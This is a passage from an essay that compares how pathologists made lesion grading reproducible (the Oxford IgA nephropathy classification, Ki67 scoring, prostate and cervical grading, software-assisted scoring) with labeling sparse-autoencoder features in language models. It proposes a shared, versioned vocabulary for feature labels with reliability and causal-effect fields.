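1. Pathologists met in Oxford in 2005 to define the candidate lesions. They tried the definitions on 40 cases, and in 2006 they rewrote the ones that people had applied differently.
2. They scored biopsies from 265 patients in eight countries. Each batch of five biopsies went to a different combination of five pathologists, and every biopsy received three to five sets of scores.
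3. They calculated an ICC for each of 24 measurements and rejected most of those below 0.40.
4. When two of the remaining measurements were nearly duplicates, they kept the one that was easier to score or less dependent on which part of the kidney the needle had sampled.
5. They tested the six remaining measurements against what happened to the patients.

The ICCs ranged from 0.90 for the share of glomeruli that were completely scarred to 0.03 for whether inflammation had spread beyond scarred tissue. Ten of the 24 ICCs were below 0.40, including those for several lesions whose definitions had looked simple.

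The group sometimes combined categories instead of rejecting a lesion with a low ICC. Adhesions, where a glomerulus sticks to its capsule, had an ICC of only 0.20 because some pathologists recorded the same lesion as an adhesion and others as partial scarring, so the group combined the two. The ICC for extra cells inside the capillaries was 0.36 when pathologists had to separate partly affected glomeruli from wholly affected ones, and 0.57 when they counted both together. Little information was lost, because the combined count had a correlation of 0.99 with the narrower one.

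The group dropped the most reproducible measurement, the share of glomeruli that were completely scarred. It closely tracked scarring in the tissue between the glomeruli, which the group kept as a measure instead because a small biopsy may contain too few glomeruli to give a good estimate of the share.

*The Oxford classification of IgA nephropathy* (Cattran, Coppo and colleagues, 2009) reports the last step, in which four of the six measurements helped predict kidney outcomes over a median follow-up of five years, even after the researchers accounted for clinical data. The four were extra cells in the tissue that supports the capillaries (M), extra cells inside the capillaries (E), partial scarring of glomeruli (S), and scarring and shrinkage of the surrounding tissue (T).

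Crescents, layers of cells that build up around the capillaries of a glomerulus, had a respectable ICC of 0.64 but were too rare in this group of patients to assess. Haas, Verhave and colleagues (2016) later pooled data on 3,096 patients, 36% of whom had crescents. Patients with crescents in at least a quarter of their glomeruli had 2.29 times the risk of kidney failure or of losing half their kidney function (95% confidence interval 1.35 to 3.91). The working group added crescents (C) to the score in *Oxford Classification of IgA nephropathy 2016* (2017).

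### Did the Oxford criteria work elsewhere?

Roberts and colleagues acknowledged that their readers had met several times and that other pathologists might agree less. *Reproducibility of Oxford Scoring in IgA Nephropathy* (Herlitz, 2023) summarizes later studies, three of which appear here beside the original ICCs.

| Lesion | Working group (ICC) | Local readers at 55 European centers against central review (kappa) | Five readers, biopsies from 50 Japanese centers (kappa) | Two experienced readers in China (kappa) |
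|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| E | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| S | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| T | 0.78–0.79 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.64 | 0.24 | – | 0.84 |

The ICCs mostly measure agreement on percentages and detailed scores, while the kappas measure agreement on a few broad categories, so the first column isn't strictly comparable with the others. Still, the kappas of 0.19 to 0.28 in Europe are low for lesions the group had selected for being reproducible. In Europe, local pathologists also had all the slides and usually knew the patient's clinical details, while the central reviewers nearly always had one slide with one stain.

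The European study also compared the scores with the patients' outcomes. *Reproducibility of the Oxford classification of immunoglobulin A nephropathy* reports that the central reviewers' M scores predicted outcomes better than the local pathologists' did, but that the local scores were better for E. The local pathologists may have scored E more accurately because they had more slides. Or they may have been more inclined to find the lesion in patients they knew were seriously ill, in which case some of E's apparent predictive value came from the clinical data.

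Not all of the lesions have consistently predicted outcomes. Moriyama, Karasawa and colleagues (2020) followed 871 patients in *Validation of the revised Oxford classification for IgA nephropathy* and found that only T predicted kidney failure in the group as a whole. Among the 445 who had not received steroids or other immunosuppressive drugs, E, S and C also predicted it. One possible reason is that the drugs work on these lesions. Effective treatment makes a lesion a weaker predictor of outcomes, however reliably pathologists identify it.

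Most of the work came at the start. *Monitoring Immune Responses in IgA Nephropathy* lists 18 pathologists from ten countries, who by my estimate filled in about 1,140 score sheets. Scoring requires only an ordinary microscope, but counting cells in every glomerulus takes time, so the group also allowed pathologists to judge M by whether more than half of the glomeruli have extra cells. In a check on 16 biopsies, this shortcut mostly gave the same result as the full count, except near the borderline.

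### Training readers on shared examples

Herlitz suspects that the gap between the single-center and multicenter studies comes mainly from training, because colleagues who discuss difficult cases come to apply the definitions in the same way. One result consistent with this is in Zelic, Giunchi and colleagues (2021), *Interchangeability of light and virtual microscopy for histopathological evaluation of prostate cancer*, where two prostate specialists who had worked together for more than seven years had weighted kappas of 0.80 to 0.89 for Grade Groups. But their estimates of how much of a tumor was pattern 4 could still differ by 40 percentage points or more.

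Feedback may produce a similar effect faster. Herlitz describes a two-year study in which general pathologists graded prostate biopsies from 755 patients, then received the reports of two specialists who had graded the same biopsies independently. The generalists' scores matched the specialists' in 47.5% of cases in the first six months (kappa 0.55) and 78.7% in the last six (kappa 0.84). The study had no comparison group without feedback, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. The generalists may also have learned habits of these two specialists that other specialists might not share.

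The longest series of tests comes from breast cancer. Pathologists stain a tumor for Ki67, a protein found in dividing cells, and report the percentage of cancer cells that are positive. In the first study by the International Ki67 in Breast Cancer Working Group, eight laboratories scored the same 100 tumors by their own methods. Repeated scores from the same laboratory agreed very closely (ICC 0.94), but scores from different laboratories agreed less (ICC 0.71). One laboratory's average score was 7.1% and another's was 23.9%.

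The second study, *An international study to increase concordance in Ki67 scoring* (Polley, Leung and colleagues, 2015), gave 16 laboratories simple rules on which cells to count and how dark a cell had to be to count as positive. The laboratories practiced on 18 images online, and their scores were compared with reference scores. When they then scored 50 new tumors, the ICC between laboratories was 0.94.

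It isn't clear how much of this gain came from the practice. During the exercise, the typical error fell from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.3, but that could have been chance (P = 0.07). The rules may account for most of the gain. The second study also used different tumors and a somewhat different set of laboratories, so the rise from 0.71 to 0.94 doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

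The first two studies used tiny discs of tissue, which left readers little choice about where to count. The third, *Analytical validation of a standardized scoring protocol for Ki67* (Leung, Nielsen and colleagues, 2016), used needle biopsies from 30 patients, which were sent to 22 laboratories that had all done the online exercise. The ICC was 0.87 when readers averaged several areas and 0.84 when they counted only the area with the most positive cells. In one biopsy, two readers using the second method chose almost the same spot but got scores of 8.6% and 26%.

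Agreement remained poor for Ki67 scores between 10% and 20%, the range where doctors often set treatment cutoffs. Of the 30 tumors, 19 received a score in this range from at least one laboratory, but none did from all 22. The working group did not yet recommend the method for treatment decisions. It later advised doctors to rely on Ki67 only when the score is 5% or less or 30% or more, which avoids the range where readers disagree most.

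Counting took three or four minutes per biopsy once the reader had chosen the areas, and the training images are free online. But a single laboratory had stained all the slides. In the first study, the ICC fell from 0.71 to 0.59 when each laboratory did its own staining. *Variability in Breast Cancer Biomarker Assessment*, which covers five years of routine practice in Sweden, still found unacceptable variation in Ki67 scores between and within laboratories. None of the three working group studies tested whether the more consistent scores predicted patients' outcomes better.

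ISUP, the society that adopted the Grade Groups, has built Pathology Imagebase, a permanent collection of reference images of prostate, bladder and kidney cancers. One expert on a panel of 24 submits a case, and the other 23 vote on it without seeing one another's votes. A case enters the main collection if at least 16 of them agree. The collection's founders expected it to help pathologists calibrate their grading, but that expectation is not evidence that it does. The voting rule also excludes the cases on which experts are most divided, so a pathologist can learn from the collection what a typical pattern 4 looks like but will learn less about the boundary between patterns 3 and 4.

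Examples don't always improve agreement. In *An international inter-rater agreement study in the challenging diagnosis of squamous dysplasia* (Patil, Jiezhen and colleagues, 2025), ten pathologists read 75 biopsies of the esophagus twice, at least four weeks apart. Between the readings, the researchers held a meeting to refine the criteria and made an illustrated atlas. Kappa was 0.35 for the first reading and 0.32 for the second. The Ki67 readers had a much narrower task, counting cells by a fixed rule, and they could compare their practice scores with reference scores. Either difference might explain why training seemed to work for them, but no study has compared the two approaches on the same task.

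### Adding a stain to the cervical grades

Stains helped experts identify several lymphomas, and a stain has also changed how pathologists grade cervical precancers. Pathologists traditionally used three grades of cervical intraepithelial neoplasia, CIN 1 to CIN 3, and the middle grade was especially hard to reproduce. In 2012, two American professional societies published the Lower Anogenital Squamous Terminology (LAST), which has two grades, low and high. When a pathologist is considering CIN 2, LAST recommends staining for p16, a protein that builds up in cells when the human papillomavirus disrupts their control of cell division. The pathologist then grades the lesion as high if the stain is clearly positive and low if it isn't.

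LAST introduced the stain and removed a grade at the same time, so either change could have caused a later rise in agreement. A European study that Bergeron and colleagues published in 2010 helps separate the two effects. Twelve pathologists read 500 cervical biopsies with the ordinary stain alone and then with p16 added. Both times, the researchers measured agreement on whether the lesion was CIN 2 or worse. The average kappa rose from 0.57 to 0.75. Fewer categories can't explain the rise, because there were two both times. Agreement was higher still on whether the p16 stain was positive, with a kappa of 0.90.

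The study also found that p16 helped pathologists detect more of the lesions that an expert panel considered high-grade. But the panel had made its diagnoses from the ordinary stain, and the study did not follow patients to see which lesions became dangerous. The lack of follow-up matters most for CIN 2. In a 2018 review of studies that monitored untreated CIN 2, Tainio and colleagues found that about half of the lesions had regressed within two years. A positive p16 stain puts a CIN 2 lesion in the same grade as CIN 3, so two pathologists can agree on a high-grade diagnosis for a lesion that would have regressed without treatment. Some doctors therefore still want the CIN grade on the report, especially for younger patients who might prefer monitoring to surgery.

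Each stain requires another slice of tissue and more laboratory work. LAST advises against using p16 on every biopsy, partly because some low-grade lesions also stain positive and could be overtreated.

### Does a computer agree with other computers?

The Ki67 group also tested whether software would remove the disagreement. In *An international multicenter study to evaluate reproducibility of automated scoring*, Rimm, Leung and colleagues sent the 30 needle biopsies from the third study to 14 laboratories, which used seven kinds of scanner and ten software packages without common instructions. The ICC for average scores was 0.83. One laboratory's results looked so different that the organizers asked it to check them, and it found that it had not followed its own procedures. With its corrected data, the ICC was 0.86, almost the same as the 0.87 that trained pathologists had achieved on these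 biopsies. All the laboratories agreed on the broad category (below 10%, 10–20% or above 20%) for 11 of the 30 tumors, the same number as the pathologists had.

The software matched trained pathologists without any shared training, which is a good result. The laboratories whose scanners came from one manufacturer did slightly better, with an ICC of 0.89, although this could be chance. But in 11 of the systems a person still chose which part of the slide to analyze, and nine needed a person to train them first.

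Some of the remaining disagreement was systematic, because certain laboratories scored consistently higher than others. A program with fixed settings gives the same answer every time it analyzes the same image, but that doesn't make the answer right. A score can be written as

$$s = t + b + e$$

where $t$ is the true percentage, $b$ is a bias that stays the same, and $e$ is an error that changes with each reading. For a human reader, $e$ might depend on fatigue or on which cells happened to catch the eye. For a fixed program rerun on the same file, $e$ doesn't change at all, so the two scores are identical whatever the value of $b$.

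Suppose 18% of a tumor's cells are truly positive. One program also counts faintly stained cells and always reports 24%, while another misses some real positives and always reports 13%. Their results will fall on opposite sides of a 20% treatment cutoff on every run, and averaging the runs won't help because it reduces random error but not bias.

A constant bias is easy to correct by running the program on slides with known scores and adjusting its settings. But the bias often depends on the slide. A program trained on darkly stained slides might undercount cells on pale ones, and nobody would notice if all the test slides came from the same laboratory. Rescanning a slide also produces a slightly different image, so a program that always gives the same file the same score may score the new scan differently.

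### Computer grading of prostate and liver biopsies

Grading a prostate biopsy takes more judgment than counting stained cells. In 2020, Bulten and colleagues trained a program on more than 5,000 prostate biopsies and tested it on 100 biopsies that 15 human readers also graded. The readers had a typical kappa of 0.82 with the experts. The program reached 0.85 and outperformed ten of the readers. On images from another institution, its kappas with two pathologists were 0.72 and 0.71. The drop may come from a change of laboratory, a change of experts, or both.

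In 2021 the team tested the program as an assistant. Fourteen readers graded 160 biopsies with and without its suggestions, and their typical kappa with the experts rose from 0.80 to 0.87 when they used it. On a second set of 87 cases, graded by an international panel of experts, it rose from 0.73 to 0.79.

When everybody sees the same suggestion, agreement can rise because people copy it, even when it is wrong. Copying doesn't seem to explain all of the rise here, because the assisted readers as a group also did better than the program alone, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes. But both studies measured success by agreement with experts, and neither tested whether assisted grades predicted the return of cancer better than unassisted ones.

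Regulators have gone furthest in accepting software for a severe form of fatty liver disease, metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH). Drug trials use liver biopsies to choose patients and to judge whether a drug has worked, so disagreement between pathologists can hide a real effect. A program called AIM-NASH scores the fat, inflammation, swollen cells and scarring in a biopsy, and a pathologist then accepts or corrects its scores. The European Medicines Agency qualified it for use in trials in March 2025, and the US Food and Drug Administration did so that December. Neither decision covers diagnosis in ordinary care.

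In the main validation study, published by Pulaski and colleagues in 2025, pathologists who used the program scored inflammation and swollen cells more accurately than those who worked alone, as judged by an expert panel. For fat and scarring, the study showed only that they were no less accurate. Scarring is the feature most closely linked to liver failure and death, so the program improved accuracy most on features that predict outcomes less well.

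The program can make trials cheaper because one pathologist checking its scores can replace the usual panel of three. The European agency qualified a fixed version, so a major change would need a new assessment. Trials that use this version will have more comparable scores, but they will also share any bias that the reviewing pathologists miss.

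## What would a shared vocabulary for features need to contain?

Most measures that raised agreement among pathologists gave every reader the same aid, such as a stain or a rule for counting cells. A feature label usually comes with no such aid, so someone who finds "plural nouns" next to a feature has only those two words and perhaps a score.

People use these labels both for single features and for whole classes of features, so a shared vocabulary would need two kinds of entry. A feature entry would describe one feature in one dictionary, and a class entry would define a name that many features can share. The table lists the fields these entries would need and the closest existing equivalent of each field.

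| Field | Entry | Contents | What exists now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Feature | Model, layer, dictionary and index | Neuronpedia's feature IDs |
| Class name | Both | A name from an agreed list | Free-text labels |
| Criteria | Class | What a member must and must not respond to | Annotators' notes on some features |
| Reference texts | Class | Clear examples, near misses and borderline cases | Stored texts that activate a feature |
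| Reliability | Both | Recurrence across seeds, agreement between raters | Figures in research papers |
| Causal effect | Feature | What changes when someone removes or amplifies the feature | Lists of promoted tokens, some intervention studies |
| Version and crosswalk | Both | Dates, methods, links from old names to new ones | Descriptions of labeling methods |

Nobody should reuse an identifier, even if its class name turns out to be wrong. The same rule applies to the permanent codes in health records.

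### Neuronpedia's public records

Neuronpedia is the closest thing to a registry. Its documentation page *SAE Features* explains that a feature's ID combines the model, the SAE and the feature's index. In gpt2-small@5-res-jb:5892, for example, "5-res" refers to the residual stream at layer 5. By March 2025, the site had more than 60 million features from 11 models and more than 50 million labels (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*).

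Language models wrote nearly all of these labels. The documentation mentions GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Visitors can also add labels or vote on existing ones. Neuronpedia once ran a game in which players wrote over 10,000 labels, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Its developers closed the game in early 2024 to focus on tools for researchers.

In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) found 140 features in a Gemma 3 model that distinguished good summaries of news articles from bad ones, and looked up their labels on the site. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model, had labeled 113 of them, using 111 different labels, and the other 27 had no label. The hand-made annotations reuse labels too often to identify single features. The Gemini labels can't serve as a list of classes, because almost every labeled feature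 has its own.

Labels for one feature can also conflict. Three language models each labeled the same Gemma 2 27B feature on Neuronpedia. One label is "languages and biological terms", another is about tissues, organs and bodily systems, and the third is about plural common nouns. All three could be partly right if the texts that activate the feature most strongly come from biology and contain many plurals. Visitors to the site can investigate by testing the feature on their own text. If it is active on "kitchens" but not on "tissue", the plural label is probably the best of the three.

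People and language models can disagree in the same way. One GPT-2 neuron on Neuronpedia has an unscored label from each. A user wrote "-s and -es endings of plural nouns", while GPT-4 Turbo described groups of letters found in common nouns or verbs.

Neuronpedia is better at recording how a label was made. For one labeling method, it gives the author, a link to the exact version of the code, and the settings, including how many tokens the explainer saw around the strongest activation. These details matter because the methods use different evidence. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) introduced a method that also shows the explainer which tokens a feature promotes, and that is better at identifying features that make the model produce a particular word. An older label may therefore describe the text that activates a feature, while a newer label for the same feature describes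 the tokens it promotes.

The feature pages don't have separate fields for criteria, near misses, recurrence across seeds or agreement between raters. But visitors can collect features in a list and describe the list, which would be enough for a first version of a class entry.

Other researchers already build on these records, so a wrong label can spread into their work. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for generating feature descriptions, takes existing labels and activating texts from Neuronpedia's bulk export.

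### Making the records searchable

Chouman and colleagues designed a more structured format, called Manifestation Units, to make parts of a neural network easier to search for. Each record has five fields, which cover the component's identity, its associated concepts, its relations to other components, its statistics, and instructions for intervening on it. Records for language models have a sixth field for measurements of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens.

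They tested the format with 50 queries on each of two image models. Of the top five results, 89.6% were relevant on one model and 96.8% on the other. A standard search over the same statistics without the structure reached 18.0% and 20.4%. Part of this gap comes from questions like "what does dimension 63 do?", which made up 20 of the 50 queries. The structured system looks up the number directly, while ordinary semantic search handles arbitrary numbers badly.

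Searching more fields sometimes gave worse results. The researchers searched GPT-2 for attention heads that other work had linked to a particular task. When they used only the concept and relation fields, the top 30 results contained 41% of those heads on average. When they used all six fields, the average fell to 20%, about the same as picking 30 of GPT-2's 144 heads at random. The identity and statistics fields interfered with the search. A feature record should still contain an identifier and statistics, but a search for a concept should probably ignore them.

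The concept field also depends on a list of concepts chosen in advance. The researchers recovered 3 of 16 reference heads when they filled the field with grammatical properties such as parts of speech, and 13 when they used descriptions of what the heads do, such as attending to the previous token. So the format still needs a good vocabulary. The researchers have tried the format only on small models, and not yet on SAE features.

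The Minimum Reporting Checklist that van der Ben and colleagues propose covers the reliability field. It asks researchers to report:

- the corpus, with its size and subject matter
- how many activating texts the explainer saw and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent draws
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of stability

The checklist is meant for papers that compare SAEs, but the same items would fit in a feature record. The record should also include the scorer's name and version, since changing the scorer could affect the scores too.

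### Turning "plural nouns" into an entry

Suppose a group wants to turn the 101 features labeled "plural nouns" into a class that other researchers can use. Researchers have tried some of the necessary steps on features, but the rest are only inferences from pathology.

| Step | Tried on features? | Counterpart in pathology |
|---|---|---|
| Write criteria and collect near misses | Near misses, but not criteria for a class | Definitions of kidney lesions in the Oxford classification |
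| Split or keep the class | Proposed but untested | Combining lesions that readers confused |
| Check recurrence across seeds | Yes | None |
| Have several raters apply the criteria | No | Oxford and Ki67 studies |
| Test on unseen text | Yes | New cases |
| Intervene on the model | Yes | Patient outcomes |
| Publish, mark as provisional, or reject | No | Provisional entries and inactive codes |

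The group must first decide what counts as a plural noun. It could require that the word take a plural verb or that it end in "-s". "Dogs" meets both criteria. "Children" and "police" take plural verbs without ending in "-s", while "news" and "mathematics" end in "-s" but take singular verbs. Words that meet only one criterion make good near misses because they show which one a feature follows. Existing labels don't make the choice obvious, since one explainer's label for a Gemma 2 feature on Neuronpedia equates plural nouns with words ending in "s". Suppose the group chooses the verb criterion, so "police" is included.

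Next, the group has to run the 101 features on the same texts to see whether they form one class. The annotators gave other features narrower names, including "plural animate nouns" (36 features) and "plural inanimate nouns" (19), so some of the 101 may belong under one of those.

The group could then use McCann's discrimination score to test a proposed split. If "plural nouns in algebra" separates a feature from its neighbors on new texts and "plural nouns" doesn't, the group has a reason to split the class. But if raters can't apply the narrower name consistently, the group should follow the Oxford pathologists and keep the broader one.

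Checking that a feature recurs reliably takes more than a few training runs. If the group trains five new dictionaries and looks for a match in each, a feature that reappears in only 55% of dictionaries would still match in all five 5% of the time. Ten matches out of ten would rule out rates below about 74% with the same confidence, and ruling out rates below 95% would take 59 out of 59. For most classes, ten runs are probably enough, provided the entry states how many were done. The group should also apply the class's reference texts to each new dictionary, because a dictionary without a match for the original feature may still contain a different feature that meets the criteria.

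Several raters would then apply the written criteria to features that none of them had labeled. As in the Oxford study, they would revise the definition after a trial and then measure agreement on a new set of features. That set should include features for plural verbs and for mathematical terms. Otherwise nearly every answer would be "yes", and the agreement figures would mean little.

Lamsiyah and colleagues offer a useful scale for the test on unseen text. They count a label as weakly supported if the only evidence is selected activating texts, and as moderately supported if it predicts activations on unseen texts. Stronger support requires near misses and evidence that the label separates the feature from similar ones. The number of near misses matters for the same reason as the number of training runs. If a feature stays inactive on 60 near misses in a row, the share of near misses that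 would activate it is probably below 5%.

The last test is to change the feature and see what the model does. If a feature has activation $h_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$, an analyst can set its activation to $h_i'$ by changing the model's activation vector $x$ to

$$x' = x + (h_i' - h_i)\,d_i$$

This leaves the rest of $x$ unchanged. Replacing $x$ with the SAE's full reconstruction would also discard everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, and the analyst couldn't tell which change caused the effect.

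For plural nouns, the obvious effect to measure is the choice of verb. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) uses pairs of phrases such as "The parents near the cars", which calls for "were", and "The parent near the cars", which calls for "was". The extra noun is useful because a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get the second phrase wrong. The paper's experiments set a single feature in Llama 3 8B to a multiple of its highest observed activation.

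*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) studied the same grammatical pattern in Pythia 70M. Removing plural features from the subject of a sentence made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to singular subjects made it produce plural verbs. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. The 101 features also come from Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, but Solinsky and Pakhomov trained their own SAEs for Pythia, so someone would have to repeat the test on the original features.

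Solinsky and Pakhomov also found that only some of the features that activate on plural nouns affect the verb. Two features could therefore meet the same activation criteria but have different effects, so each feature's entry should record its effect. Singular features influenced the verb less than plural ones. They suggest that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. If so, a vocabulary shouldn't assume that every class has an equally useful opposite.

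Researchers could fill in part of an entry for GPT-2's feature 5892 today. Its Neuronpedia record supplies the identifier, raw labels, corpus and promoted tokens in the table below. The table's other fields are either proposals or still missing.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | gpt2-small@5-res-jb:5892 |
| Class name | Plural nouns (provisional) |
| Raw labels | "plural nouns" (GPT-3.5 Turbo), "mentions of multiple entities or items" (GPT-4o mini) |
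| Criteria | Active on nouns that take a plural verb, inactive on "news" and "mathematics" |
| Reference texts | To be selected from OpenWebText, at all activation strengths |
| Recurrence across seeds | Not measured |
| Agreement between raters | Not measured |
| Result on near misses | Not measured |
| Causal effect | Promotes "apiece", "totaling" and "thirds"; effect on verbs not measured |
| Version | 1, no earlier class name |

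There are many texts to choose from, because the feature is active on about 0.255% of tokens, which would be roughly 8,000 tokens in the 24,576 excerpts Neuronpedia uses for its page.

The feature may respond to quantities of things rather than to plural nouns in general, because the tokens it promotes include "apiece" and "totaling", which tend to follow counted items, as in "three tickets totaling $90". That would fit GPT-4o mini's label better. Testing the feature on "three tickets" and on "tickets are expensive" would help to decide. If it is active only on the first, the group should reject it as a member of "plural nouns" and record why, so that the next person who finds the old label doesn't have to repeat the work.

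### Where the comparison with pathology fails

Pathologists can check their categories against patients' outcomes. The closest equivalent for features is an intervention, in which an analyst changes a feature and measures the effect on the model's output. This is a weaker check, partly because the analyst chooses which effect to measure and how strongly to change the feature. The effect also may not matter independently of the analyst's interests. Cancer recurrence matters to a patient whatever the tumor is called, but a change from "are" to "is" matters only to someone studying verbs.

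An intervention can change a model's answer without revealing how the model normally produces it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which researchers changed the answer by sending a signal along a route the model had not been using. Removing a feature that the model does use can also seem to have no effect, because the model may have a backup for it.

Interventions have one advantage over outcomes, because an analyst can run the same sentence with and without a feature, while a pathologist never sees what would have happened to the same patient with a different tumor. This could help analysts decide where a class ends. If removing a feature changes the verb after "police" just as it does after "dogs", that is a reason to include "police" in the class, much as recurrence rates gave pathologists a reason to split Gleason score 7.

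There are also far more features than tumor types. The Gemma Scope 2 collection on Neuronpedia has more than 64 million features for ten Gemma 3 models, while the four-digit codes for tumor types allow at most 10,000. The comparison is a little unfair, because a feature corresponds to a patient's tumor rather than to a diagnosis. Pathologists have sorted many millions of tumors into a few thousand categories, but nobody knows whether features would fit into so few. At four minutes per feature, one analyst would need about 2,100 working years to review the collection. The full procedure is therefore realistic only for features that people intend to rely on, and automated tests would have to sort the rest.

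Finally, entries for individual features go out of date when people switch to new models. Human tissue stays much the same, so pathologists could regrade biopsies from 1990 more than ten years later and apply what they learned to new patients. An old open model also stays available, and unlike a biopsy it can be copied by anyone, but most people will have moved on to its successors. Those need new dictionaries, so the old model's feature entries lose most of their value. Class entries should last longer, because researchers can run the same reference texts through any new model and look for features that meet the criteria. That is a good reason to put most of the human effort into the classes.

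### Would another approach work better?

The scheme assumes that ordinary words, with careful enough criteria, can describe what features represent. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) disagree, arguing in *Position* that humans and machines have different concepts and that people will have to coin new words for the machine concepts they want to understand. A good new word, in their view, is abstract enough to reuse in many contexts but specific enough to convey precise information. As a demonstration, they created one word that controls the length of a model's responses and another that makes them more varied.

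People already have the concepts of length and variety, so these examples mainly show that new words can help people instruct a model. They are weaker evidence that people can learn a model's own concepts this way. If Hewitt and colleagues are right, better English definitions should stop improving agreement at some point. People who learn a made-up name from examples alone should then predict a feature's activations better than people who read the best available description. The record format allows such names. Pathologists coined "NIFTP" for a thyroid tumor, and they could apply the name because it came with criteria.

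Two proposals take a different lesson from medicine and classify what goes wrong in a model's behavior. *Medicine for artificial intelligence* (2025) lists 45 disorders in nine chapters and distinguishes, for example, between kinds of hallucination. In *Model Medicine*, Jeong (2026) compares interpretability to anatomy and argues that the field lacks a clinical side. His classification includes conditions such as "Shell Drift Syndrome", each with diagnostic criteria. He says that the criteria have had limited testing and the part on treatment is entirely theoretical.

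One advantage of classifying behavior is that the same categories can apply to different models, since one can look for hallucinations in any chatbot. If the categories work as intended, engineers who read the same transcripts should choose the same disorder (reliability), and the diagnosis should predict which repair succeeds (validity). Feature labels face the same two tests. The approaches could also support each other. With a reliable list of behavioral disorders, researchers could ask which features predict or cause a disorder that people already care about, which would let them check feature classes against something closer to patient outcomes.

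A more pragmatic objection is that a label only has to be good enough for its task. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) predict, before an AI agent acts, whether it needs to use an external tool. A classifier that uses the model's raw activations makes better predictions than one that uses SAE features. They use the SAE features anyway, because a person investigating a warning can see which features caused it and read their labels. Those labels don't need to mean the same thing in other projects.

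The study of news summaries gives the pragmatists some support. Haldar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 74 Gemma 3 features, and it agreed with experts about the coherence of summaries better than the model's own ratings did (an alpha of 0.68 against 0.50). Yet the public labels for the features they studied didn't explain why the features were useful, since the largest recognizable groups of labels were about numbers and computer code. They point out that a label written from general web text describes what a feature does on that text, and may not describe its role in a particular task.

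If the pragmatists are right, labels written for one task should help people with that task more than shared labels do, and standardizing labels should bring little benefit. That seems plausible for a single team with a single monitor, but less likely once people reuse labels, as Haldar and colleagues themselves tried to do. A shared entry could include notes on a feature's role in particular tasks, but people would still need to be able to tell whether two teams are describing the same feature.

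Fixed labels might also become unnecessary if a tool could describe a model's activations on demand. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* lists one such tool, Natural Language Autoencoders, which translates activations into plain English. A description written for a particular moment could include context that doesn't fit in a short label, and nobody would have to maintain a list of names.

Researchers can test this approach by checking whether repeated descriptions of the same activation lead readers to the same conclusions. If one run describes an activation as "plural nouns in algebra" and the next as "mathematical terms", readers should still make the same predictions about which new texts would produce it. If they agree as well as readers of a fixed entry do, a shared vocabulary would add little for anyone inspecting a single response. But counting how often something happens, or comparing this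 year's model with last year's, would still require sorting the descriptions into categories, and sorting old lymphoma reports this way proved unreliable.
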